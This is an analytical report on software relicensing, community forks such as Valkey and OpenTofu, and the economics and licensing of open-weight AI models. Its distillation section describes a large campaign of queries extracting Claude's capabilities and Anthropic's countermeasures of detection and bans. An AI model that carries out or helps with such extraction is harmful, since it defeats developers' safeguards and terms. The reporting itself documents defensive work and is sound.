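Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only those who accept it. If the host downloads K3, accepts the terms and starts selling access without a separate agreement, Moonshot could sue it for breach of contract. But if the host gets the file from somebody else and never accepts any terms, Moonshot might have no claim against it. Trade secret law would hardly help with a file that anyone can download. The European Union has a separate right that protects databases, but it is also unclear whether weights count as a database.

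This uncertainty mainly hurts developers who use restrictive licences. If copyright does not cover weights, users of an MIT-licensed model lose little, because they never needed copyright permission. But a clause restricting hosting could become much harder to enforce, at least against companies that obtained the weights indirectly.

Even a legally doubtful hosting clause may work in practice, because large hosts are easy to identify and their corporate customers dislike legal risk. A host may also want the developer's help to have a new model running on launch day. Distillation bans are harder to enforce. RedMonk notes that developers generally object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than as copyright infringement. A lab can look for suspicious queries to its own paid service and close the accounts behind them, but it cannot see what somebody does with downloaded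 weights.

### OpenMDW and the dispute over its approval

Developers who want to give everything away have a smaller legal problem. A licence written for software may not mention every part of a model release, which can contain code, weights, data and documentation, and different kinds of rights may cover each part. The Linux Foundation wrote the OpenMDW licence to fill this gap, and Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026 (*For Approval*, Dolan 2026).

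OpenMDW-1.1 is about as short as the MIT licence. It covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, and lets people use everything in the release without restriction. Anyone who passes the material on must keep the licence text and the notices. The licence places no limits on outputs, so users may distil the model. NVIDIA had adopted it for 19 models by the time of the submission, and Arcee AI and Poolside also use it.

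OpenMDW-1.1 has one further condition about lawsuits. Under Apache 2.0, someone who claims in court that the software infringes a patent loses the patent rights that the licence granted. OpenMDW-1.1 extends this to copyright claims and ends all of the claimant's rights under the licence, unless the claimant was responding to a lawsuit. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a publisher that used an OpenMDW model and sued the developer, claiming that the model infringes the publisher's books, would lose its permission to use that model.

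The submission started a long argument on the Initiative's mailing list, partly about which standard to apply. Richard Fontana of Red Hat, quoted in a reply by Dolan, objected that OpenMDW also works as a plain software licence, and that the Initiative should not classify it as an "AI license" and judge it more loosely. The lawyer McCoy Smith, quoted by Fontana (2026) in *For Approval*, answered that AI licences must satisfy the Open Source AI Definition as well as the Open Source Definition. Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, asked whether the licence encourages sharing. She considers a few conditions acceptable because they indirectly help the stock of shared software grow.

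Open Source For You reports that the review also raised the questions of whether people who redistribute weights should have duties like those attached to source code, and whether a model can count as open without its training data. OpenMDW does not require developers to release any data. Like MIT and Apache 2.0, it covers whatever the developer chooses to publish, so a developer could release weights alone under any of the three licences without meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

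RedMonk reported on 3 September that the thread had passed 90 messages and that concerns about "triggers and definitions" might cause the proposal to fail. Under the Open Source Initiative's guidelines as of 2021, a decision is normally due 60 days after submission, which would have been 12 October. The Initiative does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. If it refused approval, people could still use NVIDIA's models, because the licence itself gives them permission, but companies that accept only approved licences might avoid the models.

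## How community forks form and what keeps them going

When a vendor adds a hosting clause, a host can pay, drop the product, or carry on from the last open version. Copying that version takes minutes, but somebody other than the vendor then has to fix security holes, keep the program compatible with the software it works with, and build the new features users expect. Few relicensed projects have found anyone willing to keep doing this for years.

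### What a fork needs

A community fork takes its code and licence terms from the last open version. Amazon started OpenSearch, its fork of Elasticsearch, from version 7.10.2, which was still under Apache 2.0, a licence that put almost no limits on what Amazon could sell. OpenTofu started from Terraform code under the Mozilla Public License, a mild copyleft licence. Companies that distribute the code must share their changes to the original files but can keep the rest of their products private. This suited firms that already sold services around Terraform.

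A fork also needs people who can maintain the code. Stephen Walli of Microsoft, who moderated a panel on forks at the open source developer conference FOSDEM (2025), said a fork succeeds only if the owner has put the whole community at risk and a respected member of that community volunteers to anchor the fork. He was generalising from experience and from few cases, since by his count open source had seen only seven or eight big forks before about 2015.

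Someone has to pay the developers who maintain a fork. According to heise's *Terraform competitor OpenTofu joins the CNCF in sandbox status*, five companies promised OpenTofu a total of nineteen full-time developers for at least five years.

Sponsors of a fork often compete with each other, and none of them wants another sponsor to close the project again. A foundation can reassure them by owning the project's name and preventing any single company from controlling decisions. Scalr, one of OpenTofu's sponsors, stresses in *How OpenTofu's Community-First Approach is Reshaping Infrastructure as Code* that the Linux Foundation holds all the OpenTofu trademarks. A Red Hat manager on the FOSDEM panel said that customers and partners now hesitate to join projects that one company dominates, because they fear another relicensing.

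### Matching commits to employers

Foster's 2024 study of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis shows where their forks found developers and who employed them. Foster collected the commits to each project's main GitHub repository and matched contributors to employers using the company listed in their profile or a company email address. If these didn't identify the employer, she searched LinkedIn and the web or asked people in the project. This was too slow to do for everyone, so she did it only for regular contributors. The threshold was ten commits for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and five for the other forks.

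Counts of commits and lines of code can each be misleading. One commit may correct a single word or add thousands of lines, and line counts rise sharply when someone reformats old code. Foster therefore reports both, though neither measures planning, design or community work.

### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

The licence change made almost no difference to who wrote Elasticsearch. Elastic's regular contributors added 96% of new lines in both the year before the change and the year after, and 95% in the year to August 2024. Over the same three periods, the number of regular outside contributors fell from three to two to one.

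Amazon therefore had almost nobody to recruit. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the license change later worked on OpenSearch, and five of them were already Amazon employees, including one who had moved from Elastic a few months earlier.

In OpenSearch's first year, seven regular contributors from Amazon added 80% of the new lines of code, and two from elsewhere added 7%. In the year to September 2024, 40 from Amazon added 63%, and six from elsewhere added 11%. Foster concludes that the project was gradually becoming more diverse.

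Her commit figures are much weaker evidence for this. The share of commits from Amazon's regular contributors rose from 34% to 49%, while the share from regular outsiders fell from 15% to 13%. Part of Amazon's rise may come from the ten-commit threshold, since some of its staff could have made too few commits in the first year to count as regular contributors. But one employee of Aiven, a company that sells hosted databases, wrote about three quarters of the lines that regular outsiders added in the later year. OpenSearch clearly gained developers, but it is doubtful that it came to depend less on Amazon.

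### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform's development also changed little. In the year after relicensing, the project still had only two regular outside contributors, who together added 353 lines, while HashiCorp's regular contributors added 672,393.

After HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence, more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking it to return to an open-source licence. When it did not, the organisers announced a fork, OpenTofu, 15 days after the licence change. In the fork's first year, 31 people from 11 organisations made at least five commits each, and all of them were new to Terraform's code.

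This is hard to reconcile with Walli's second rule, unless a respected user counts as a member of the community. Foster notes that the best-known successful forks of the past were led by people from the original project. OpenTofu's developers started without experience on the original project, but many had employers that could afford to let them learn the code.

Three companies wrote most of the fork's new code. Spacelift's ten developers added 55% of the new lines, Env0's six added 17% and Scalr's three added 8%. All three companies sell services for running Terraform that compete with HashiCorp's own. Promises of support did not reliably predict who would write code. Harness, another of the five main sponsors, made 17 commits in the first year, compared with Spacelift's 328. Gruntwork is not among the 11 organisations, though it may have helped in other ways.

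### Redis and Valkey

Redis had twelve regular outside contributors before relicensing, but in the six months afterwards no outsider made five or more commits. A few made one to three, which Foster thinks was work they had already started. Five commits is harder to reach in six months than in a year, but the shorter period cannot explain why all twelve fell below that number at once.

Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten companies in its first six months, and 18 of them had contributed to Redis. By the end of the first year, according to Foster's 2026 figures, it had 52 regular contributors from 13 companies, and 22 of them had worked on Redis. Most of the growth came from people without a Redis background, whose number rose from 11 to 30.

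Amazon employed 13 of the first 29 developers, more than any other company. Together they made 149 commits, but a single developer at Tencent Cloud made 92. Google's two developers added 41% of the new lines, mostly through two changes to the code's formatting.

| Fork | Period | Regular contributors | Had worked on the original | Largest employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch | First year | 9 | 9, including occasional contributors | Amazon (7 people) |
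| OpenTofu | First year | 31 | 0 | Spacelift (10 people) |
| Valkey | First six months | 29 | 18 | Amazon (13 people) |

*Regular contributors made at least ten commits to OpenSearch, or at least five to OpenTofu or Valkey.*

Foster observes that OpenTofu and Valkey, which began in a foundation, drew on more organisations than OpenSearch, which began inside Amazon, but the foundation may not be the cause. Several companies needed OpenTofu and Valkey from the start, and a group of competitors has good reason to choose a neutral owner. Amazon could start OpenSearch alone and ran it for more than three years before handing it to the Linux Foundation. A fork can evidently last without a neutral owner as long as one rich company needs it.

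### Whether outside contributors leave

The sudden departure of outsiders from Redis seems unusual. In *Before and After the Switch*, Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link (2026) compared the year before relicensing with the year after at four projects: MongoDB, Terraform, Kibana (Elastic's dashboard tool) and Schema Registry (a program for managing data formats). They grouped contributors as core, regular or occasional and separated the vendor's staff from outsiders.

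Lumbard and colleagues found that outside core contributors did not leave en masse after vendors relicensed their projects. Some core contributors did less, while some inactive contributors became active again. Overall activity stayed roughly level or fell modestly, and the vendors' own staff made most of the commits both before and after the change. They suggest that relicensing "may stall community growth".

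The Redis figures do not contradict this. Vendor staff made most of the commits in all four of these projects, so outsiders had less influence to begin with. At Redis, outsiders made more commits than the company did, and their employers were ready to pay them to work on a fork. The suggestion about stalled growth is more tentative. A mature project may stop growing whatever its licence, and comparing two years of the same project cannot show what would have happened without the licence change, which would take a comparison with similar projects that stayed open.

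### The forks in 2026

RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) notes that forks typically decline soon after they begin, but Valkey has not. Apart from two months in 2025, its developers have made slightly more commits than Redis's since the split. It also has more active contributors, though usually by fewer than ten.

AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports a much bigger lead for Valkey than RedMonk found, with development at nearly double Redis's pace. The two results are not directly comparable, because AWS counted contributors and merged pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers accepted), and each pull request can contain several commits. AWS also sells Valkey as a service and employs more Valkey contributors than anyone else. RedMonk's figure is probably safer, since RedMonk found a smaller gap even though Amazon and Google are its customers.

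Estimates of Valkey's size vary just as widely. Valkey (2026) gives 346 active contributors for 2025, but that includes anyone who reported a problem. AWS counts more than 225 people who submitted changes over two years. Foster's count of 52 regular contributors is a better measure of how many people keep the project going.

Valkey still depends heavily on Amazon. RedMonk found 30 contributors at Amazon and at least three each at Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google. Amazon has also brought in users. AWS, its cloud business, says that tens of thousands of customers have moved hundreds of thousands of clusters, or groups of servers, to Valkey. A company that already hosts a customer's database can make such a move easy in a way that a volunteer project cannot.

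OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a branch of the Linux Foundation, in April 2025 as a sandbox project, the entry level for young projects. In its announcement of the fifth OpenTofu Day, CNCF (2026) said that the conversation had moved from early adoption to production use and long-term sustainability. OpenTofu's list of supporters is a weaker sign of its current health. The list had 163 companies and 791 individuals both when the project joined the CNCF and in mid-2026, so it is probably best read as a record of the original protest.

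OpenBao is a fork of HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords, keys and other secrets for programs that need them. TechTarget's *Nvidia adopts OpenBao, open source fork of HashiCorp's Vault* reports that IBM engineers started it in late 2023, a few months before IBM announced it would buy HashiCorp. OpenBao continued because it belonged to the Linux Foundation and other employers began supporting it. One IBM engineer remains a core maintainer. Alexander Scheel, who leads development, worked on Vault at HashiCorp and on OpenBao at GitLab before moving to ControlPlane, a British consultancy, in March 2026.

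OpenBao has grown since then. Nvidia joined its public list of adopters in May 2026, and eight companies now sell support for it. In *Why We Are Throwing Our Weight Behind OpenBao*, ControlPlane commits to sustaining the core maintainers while selling a version to businesses. About 75% of ControlPlane's OpenBao clients and strongest leads are outside the United States, where worries about depending on foreign suppliers have helped the project.

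The group doing most of the work on OpenBao is still small. OpenSSF's *Announcing OpenBao v2.6* (2026) credits 42 first-time contributors to the August release, but only eight people made ten or more changes. Hofer, in *Sustainable Secrets Management with OpenBao*, puts the number of co-maintainers and moderators at 15 to 20. OpenBao's scale is also far smaller than that of HashiCorp, which had more than 4,300 business customers in 2023.

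OpenSearch has been a Linux Foundation project since September 2024, but Foster said at FOSDEM a few months later that Amazon still dominated it. In 2026 she used stars and copies on GitHub as a rough substitute for usage figures and found that all three relicensed projects had lost some users to their forks. The shift was larger for OpenTofu and Valkey than for OpenSearch. Stars measure interest better than use, so this is weak evidence of how many companies switched.

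### Why most relicensed projects have no lasting fork

Foster chose her three cases because their forks had lasted. Her data show how such forks differ from one another, but not how the forked projects differ from those that nobody forked.

Her count of five lasting forks among about 18 relicensed projects comes to 28%, but it leaves out at least one fork, Pekko. Developers created Pekko after Akka, a toolkit for building programs that spread their work over many processors or machines, moved from Apache 2.0 to the Business Source License in 2022. The Apache Software Foundation (2024) made Pekko a full project in May 2024, by which time other tools, including Apache Flink and the Play Framework, had started to use it. Including Pekko brings the count to six lasting forks from four vendors' decisions and raises the share to about a third.

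The true share is probably lower. CHAOSS, which publishes Foster's data, still accepts additions to its list of licence changes. Forks attract attention, so most of the changes missing from the list probably didn't lead to one.

HashiCorp moved Terraform, Vault and Vagrant, a tool for setting up developers' test machines, to the same new licence at the same time. Terraform and Vault got lasting forks, but Foster found none for Vagrant. The difference probably lies in how much other companies stood to lose, since several businesses depended on selling services around Terraform.

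The lack of a MongoDB fork is harder to explain, because hosts had plenty of money at stake. The likely reason is that its last open version was under the AGPL, as RedMonk notes. A host that forked it would have had to share its changes, and large internet companies avoided AGPL code anyway. Elasticsearch and Redis had permissive licences, so hosts could fork them with few restrictions. Rather than fork MongoDB, AWS sold a compatible service, DocumentDB.

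Ordinary users could have forked MongoDB without the hosting companies, but most had little reason to, because the new licence imposed no obligations on a company that ran the database for itself. Most Elasticsearch users also had little reason to fork, but they got a fork because Amazon wanted one. A vendor that starts out under the AGPL may therefore be less likely to be forked later, since the companies best able to pay for a fork are the least willing to use AGPL code.

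### Who pays

Most of the companies that paid for the forks in Foster's study had been hurt by the new licences. Amazon had been selling Elasticsearch as a service. Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr faced a licence that barred products competing with HashiCorp's. Valkey's developers came largely from hosts such as Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, although Ericsson, a telecoms equipment maker, also contributed a good deal.

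Other forks fit this pattern less well. ControlPlane supports OpenBao partly because it can sell services around it. Pekko relied on dozens of volunteers who wanted software built on Akka to still have an open base. OpenVox, the January 2025 fork of Puppet, followed the decision by Puppet's owner to stop publishing ready-to-install packages, not a licence change. The community had replacement packages available within about a week. Ben Ford, who worked at Puppet for about 13 years before helping to set up the fork, told the FOSDEM panel that several paying Puppet customers wanted OpenVox to succeed because they planned to stay with Puppet but did not want to depend on a single supplier.

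Older forks show that a strong group of developers does not always win over users. Developers of OpenOffice and MySQL started LibreOffice and MariaDB around the time Oracle acquired Sun Microsystems, which owned both originals. Foster (2024), in *License Changes, Forks, and Project Health*, judges that LibreOffice overtook OpenOffice because both contributors and users moved to it. MariaDB attracted a larger contributor community than MySQL, but MySQL remained widely used.

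## What relicensing did for the vendors, and why some reversed

Vendors relicensed to earn more from their software, but it is hard to tell whether they succeeded. Many are private and publish no accounts. In August 2024 Rachel Stephens, an analyst at RedMonk, looked at four publicly traded vendors: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which makes software for moving streams of data between programs. She plotted each company's revenue, market value and net income over time and marked the date of its licence change.

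### Before and after at four companies

The companies' revenue kept growing after the licence changes, at about the same rate as before. None of them was profitable at the time, and their market values moved in different directions.

| Company | Went public | Changed licence | Market value after the change, to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2017 | October 2018 | Grew enormously |
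| Elastic | October 2018 | January 2021 | Grew moderately |
| HashiCorp | December 2021 | August 2023 | Fell |
| Confluent | June 2021 | December 2018 | No figures from before the change |

Stephens found no clear link between relicensing and a higher valuation. Three of the four companies were clients of her firm, so she had little reason to understate their success.

Only three companies in her already small sample can be compared before and after relicensing, because Confluent changed its licence while it was still private. HashiCorp has only eight months of useful share-price data after its change, because IBM agreed to buy it in April 2024 and the price mostly reflected IBM's offer from then on.

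Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which lowered what investors would pay for companies whose profits were years away. By then, MongoDB had used its new licence for more than three years. HashiCorp went public just before the rise and relicensed after it. The gap between their valuations may be due more to this timing than to their licences.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows how the companies would have done under their old licences. Suppose a vendor with $100 million in revenue is growing by 30% a year, and hosts are about to take enough customers to cut that to 20%. If relicensing prevents the slowdown, the vendor has $220 million in revenue after three years instead of $173 million, but its growth rate is the same as before relicensing. Relicensing could also have hurt a vendor whose growth stayed steady, if it would have grown faster with the goodwill of open source.

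### The companies in 2026

MongoDB has done best since then. Its revenue rose 23% to $2.46 billion in the year to January 2026, and its net loss fell from $129 million to $71 million (MongoDB, 2026). In September it announced its third profitable quarter in a row and more than 70,600 customers, almost ten times as many as when it relicensed (MongoDB, 2026). Wheatley (2026) reports a fourth profitable quarter, with net income of $60.9 million on revenue of $781.7 million, which brings profit over the four quarters to about $122 million. Investors were still disappointed because revenue growth had slowed from 30% to 24%, and the shares were down 20% for the year.

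Elastic is growing more slowly and still loses money. AP's *Elastic* (2025) reports a loss of $51.3 million on revenue of $423.5 million for the quarter to October 2025. In the quarter to July 2026, revenue rose 15% to $478 million (Elastic, 2026). StockStory's *Elastic’s (NYSE:ESTC) Q2 CY2026* (2026) reports an operating loss of 4.9% of revenue for that quarter, up from 2.3% a year earlier. By Elastic's own adjusted measure, which leaves out costs such as paying staff in shares, it made an operating profit of $77 million.

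The two companies sell different products, and MongoDB has had to compete with AWS's imitation of its database since 2019, so the lack of a fork may not be why MongoDB did better.

IBM has bought both HashiCorp and Confluent. It completed the HashiCorp purchase in February 2025 at $35 a share, less than half the $80 that investors had paid when the company went public. IBM (2025) then offered $31 a share for Confluent, valuing it at $11 billion, and IBM (2026) completed that purchase in March 2026. Confluent had gone public at $36 a share. These were poor results for the first public shareholders, but they don't show that relicensing failed. HashiCorp's share price had fallen before it changed the licence, and IBM may have paid more for products that rivals could not freely resell.

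### Did hosts start to pay?

The best reply to Stephens's finding is that vendors may not have relicensed to grow faster. A commenter on Slashdot's *Changing Open Source Licenses to Proprietary?* argued that a company might relicense to reduce the risk from competitors who reuse its code. A vendor might also want hosts to sign paid agreements, which could be worth having even if too small to affect its overall growth rate.

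MongoDB's deal with Alibaba Cloud is the clearest example of such an agreement. In October 2019, a year after adopting the SSPL, MongoDB (2019) announced that Alibaba Cloud would offer an authorised MongoDB service. CRN's *MongoDB Allies With Alibaba To Bring Database Cloud Service To China* calls this an OEM agreement, in which one company sells another's product as part of its own range. Alibaba Cloud said the deal made it the only cloud provider with the latest version of MongoDB. MongoDB (2023) later extended the partnership for four years and said usage had grown eightfold since 2019. The announcements do not give a price, but the timing and the access to new versions suggest that the licence gave MongoDB something to sell.

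The SSPL probably made much less difference to AWS. RedMonk points out that AWS released DocumentDB only about three months after MongoDB relicensed, which is too little time to build a database service. AWS must have decided to write its own version while MongoDB was still under the AGPL. RedMonk leaves open whether the AGPL would have been enough to deter Chinese hosts, so the stricter licence may have mattered in Alibaba's case.

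Relicensing is harder to credit for the partnership between Redis and Microsoft, which predates it by almost four years. In May 2020 Redis Labs (2020), as the vendor was then called, announced that Microsoft would offer the enterprise edition of Redis on Azure. Redis was still under the BSD licence, so Microsoft could host the free edition without an agreement.

On the day Redis relicensed in March 2024, Microsoft's *Redis license update* promised that all tiers of its Redis service would continue under the partnership, including those running the free edition. Microsoft now needed permission to host new versions of that edition, so the licence change could have brought Redis extra money. In Redis's own announcement, a Microsoft executive welcomed "exclusive access to expanded features" for Azure customers. Neither statement mentions payment. AWS and Google backed Valkey instead of making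 a similar agreement with Redis.

Redis also told smaller service providers that they would have to partner with it to keep building on its software. That may have led to many deals too small to make the news.

Hosts also sign agreements when no hosting clause forces them to. Readers brought up Grafana, a program for displaying data about computer systems, in an LWN discussion of Trollope's announcement that Redis was returning to open source. AWS announced a partnership with Grafana's vendor in December 2020, when the program was still under Apache 2.0. Microsoft licenses the commercial edition, although the free one is now under the AGPL. Hosts will evidently pay for extra features or a vendor's help, so a deal signed after relicensing is only weak evidence that the new licence caused it.

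### Elastic returns to open source

In August 2024, about 43 months after it dropped Apache 2.0, Elastic announced that it would add the AGPL as a licence for Elasticsearch and Kibana. Its founder, Shay Banon, wrote on Elastic's blog that the original change had been painful but "it worked". He said that Amazon was now fully invested in OpenSearch, that most of the confusion between the two companies' products had gone, and that AWS had named Elastic its partner of the year. He had always hoped that Elastic would feel safe enough to return, and he said the AGPL would also end any argument over whether the company could call its software open source. He denied that relicensing had been a mistake or that Elastic was reversing because business was bad.

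Banon had an interest in presenting the episode as a success, but his explanation fits what Elastic said in 2021, when it complained mainly about Amazon and Amazon's use of the Elasticsearch name. Once Amazon had its own product under a different name, Elastic had less need for a hosting clause. But relicensing had solved the problem by provoking Elastic's biggest rival into building a competing product. A win in Elastic's trademark case might have ended the confusion over the name without a fork.

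Elastic gave up little when it reversed. Elastic's *DevRel newsletter September 2024* (2024) says the AGPL applies to the free portions of the source code, which users can still choose to take under the SSPL or the Elastic License. The company did not change the terms of its ready-built packages, according to ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust*.

### Redis follows

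Redis reversed after about 13 months. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the software and blogs as antirez, rejoined the company in November 2024 and soon asked colleagues about moving to the AGPL. He learned that they had long been debating it, and that many had preferred the AGPL even before the company chose the SSPL. He sided with them because he thought the SSPL had "failed to be accepted by the community" and he wanted to release his new feature, a data type called vector sets, as open source. On 1 May 2025 the company released Redis 8 with the AGPL as an additional license option. Sanfilippo writes that he can't take credit for the change and hopes only that he "contributed a little bit".

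Redis's chief executive, Trollope, said that relicensing had achieved its goal, because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had hurt the company's relationship with its community. This is an odd definition of success, because Redis had told hosts in 2024 that they would need agreements to offer new versions, and the fork let AWS and Google avoid needing one. The company may have been happy with either result, or it may have settled on this goal afterwards.

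Sanfilippo's post does not mention Valkey, but RedMonk finds it implausible that the fork played no role in the company's discussions. The timing supports that view, since Redis had lost developers and users to Valkey over the previous year.

The new terms differ from the ones Redis used before 2024. Redis still offers its two source-available licences alongside the AGPL, which is stricter than the earlier BSD licence. But search, JSON and time-series features that were already source-available before the 2024 change are now part of the core product under the AGPL. Users who can accept the AGPL therefore have more open-source features than before Redis relicensed.

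Neither vendor gave hosts back what they had lost, because the AGPL does not let hosts keep their changes private. Some hosts may therefore still want a commercial licence. RedMonk suggests that commercial open source may settle on the AGPL, noting that Grafana, MinIO and Zitadel moved to it directly from Apache licences.

### Who came back, and which vendors have not reversed

There is little sign that contributors returned after the reversals. Elasticsearch had few to win back, and most of those who left Redis had gone to Valkey. By RedMonk's count, Valkey has mostly kept its small lead over Redis in commits since Redis reversed. Many Valkey developers work for hosting companies that now sell it and have no obvious reason to move them back to Redis.

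The evidence about users is mostly anecdotal. Willison (2025) had expected to make little use of vector sets because of the "janky license", and was delighted that he no longer had to worry about it. But a company that has already moved to Valkey would have to migrate again to return, and would need a better reason than an open licence, which Valkey already offers. Trust may also take longer to restore than an open licence. Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, told ITPro that Elastic's return was "great news", but others in the industry doubted that the community would trust the company again.

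MongoDB has kept the SSPL. HashiCorp's products and the restricted parts of Confluent's platform also appear to have remained source-available under IBM. These vendors might lose more by reversing than Elastic and Redis did. MongoDB has no fork, and its agreement with Alibaba, which should run until about 2027, could be worth less if Alibaba were free to host new versions under the AGPL. HashiCorp has a fork, OpenTofu, but the AGPL would give HashiCorp little protection from the companies behind it, because they already publish their changes to the code and could probably accept the AGPL and keep competing.

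## Why AI labs release weights and what makes them stop

Software vendors gave their code away to win users and restricted it later to earn more from them. AI labs that publish weights face a similar choice, with far more money at stake. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told analysts at a 2025 conference that open-weight models cost a lot to develop and often have no obvious way to recover that cost. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," he said, according to RedMonk. Yet about half of the 96 models RedMonk tracks are open in some form.

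### What labs gain from releasing weights

Nvidia has the simplest reason to release weights. It sells the chips that everyone who runs an open model needs, so it can give its Nemotron models away and earn the money back on hardware. It also funds other developers. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a US startup that released its first open-weight model in October 2026.

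Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a business that builds on its Qwen models may rent Alibaba's servers to run them. By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). But Alibaba's link between free models and paid business is looser than Nvidia's, because people can run Qwen on anyone's servers. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models in the United States without paying any Chinese developer. A cloud company can also attract customers with a model that nobody else has, and in spring 2026 Alibaba offered two new Qwen models only through its own cloud.

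The software companies most like Nvidia and Alibaba are hosts such as Amazon, rather than vendors such as MongoDB, which mainly had the product itself to sell.

Meta and Google pay for their models largely out of advertising. That income lets them afford to release weights, but it doesn't explain why they would, since it can also pay for closed models. Google keeps its main Gemini models closed and publishes the smaller Gemma models, which it distils from Gemini. Meta published Llama for years and then launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Such companies may publish models because free ones limit what their rivals can charge. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which force down the price of the branded version. Because Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, it loses less when AI prices fall than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

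Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released weights to win developers despite starting from a weaker position. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* says that after ChatGPT, Chinese developers gained users around the world with models that were worse than the best American ones but open to varying degrees. Many people will try a second-best model if it is free, but few will pay for a closed one. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of business use on the marketplace OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's customers compare models on price, so the share across all businesses is probably much lower.

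Riehle gives the same reason for young software vendors, and it should weaken in the same way once a lab starts to catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and Moonshot gave it a hosting clause that K2 did not have. But ChinaTalk says some people in these labs are real idealists.

The Chinese government also supports open models, but it is unclear how much money it provides. A joint report by two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) says that China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It says the leading developers survive heavy losses with the help of state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. RedMonk points to an $8 billion national AI investment fund. ChinaTalk had argued in the spring that Beijing praised open source in policy documents but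 had not paid for it, and that officials preferred to spend on hardware.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A state fund that buys shares in Zhipu keeps the company in business whether or not Zhipu releases the weights of its next model. State money may let Chinese labs keep releasing weights for longer without giving them much reason to do so. The software vendors had no comparable backer and depended on customers and investors.

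### Costs, investors and cheaper hosts

Software vendors also had high development costs, but the software they paid for stayed useful longer than an AI model does. Ten years of MongoDB's research went into one database, and each version built on the last. A lab has to train a new model every few months to keep up. ChinaTalk says the leading Chinese labs, unlike the American ones, cannot spend tens of billions of dollars.

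Chinese labs are also finding it harder to obtain computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts their access to large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Each model would then have to earn money for longer, which would make it more expensive to give away.

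Investors put pressure on both open software companies and AI labs. The evidence is mostly circumstantial for the software companies, but ChinaTalk says outright that Chinese labs are turning to closed models to make money and "hook investors". These labs have much less capital than their American rivals. By ChinaTalk's figures, Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. But labs have not all responded in the same way. Alderson notes that DeepSeek's licence became more permissive while others tightened theirs.

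Competition from hosts is the pressure that software vendors would recognise most easily. Alderson writes that dozens of companies run open models for customers, generally at less than a tenth of what the leading closed models cost. A host can undercut the lab because it has no training costs to recover. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on training and sells 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) before a newer model takes over. Training then costs 60 cents per million tokens. If running the model costs another 50 cents, the lab must charge $1.10 to break even, while a host profits at any price above 50 cents. These figures are invented, but any lab that relies on selling access faces such a gap.

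A hosting clause can recover some of this money from hosts, but it does not apply to companies that run a model for their own use. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and it has paid their developers nothing. A lab that wants such companies to pay has to add a clause aimed at large users or keep the weights private.

### Distillation

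A rival can distil a model without its weights by sending it millions of questions. Many labs distil their own models but object when competitors do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign by MiniMax of more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at Claude's coding and tool-use skills. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax adjusted within 24 hours. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. RedMonk calls such accusations unsubstantiated. Outsiders can hardly check them because the evidence Anthropic cites comes from its own account records.

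Claude was distilled even though it is closed, so withholding weights does not prevent distillation, but it does let a lab defend against it. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had restricted changes to conversation history, added a system to detect bulk extraction, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The company said these measures cut the amount of reasoning text that others could extract by 90% to 99%, but also reduced its revenue and caused some disruption to legitimate users. Such defences would not work on a downloaded model, because a rival could query it without limit, or skip distillation and train the weights further. RedMonk attributes American labs' growing reluctance to publish weights partly to fear of such use by rivals.

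For labs that are behind, distillation has the opposite effect. It lets them build a fairly good model cheaply, and a lab that spent little on a model can more easily give it away. Better defences against distillation could therefore reduce open releases even if no Chinese lab changed its mind about openness. In an early sign of this, The Business Times reports that Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing and much smaller model.

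Software vendors faced only a weak form of this pressure. AWS had to write its own imitation of MongoDB, whereas a lab that distills a competitor's model gets much of its training data from the model it is copying.

### The safety case for withholding weights

Some AI labs say that weights can be too dangerous to share, an argument that none of the four software vendors made about its code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the argument in a statement the company published on 27 July 2026. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he thinks a powerful open model may pose a higher risk than a closed one, because it is very hard to apply guardrails to it or monitor its use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

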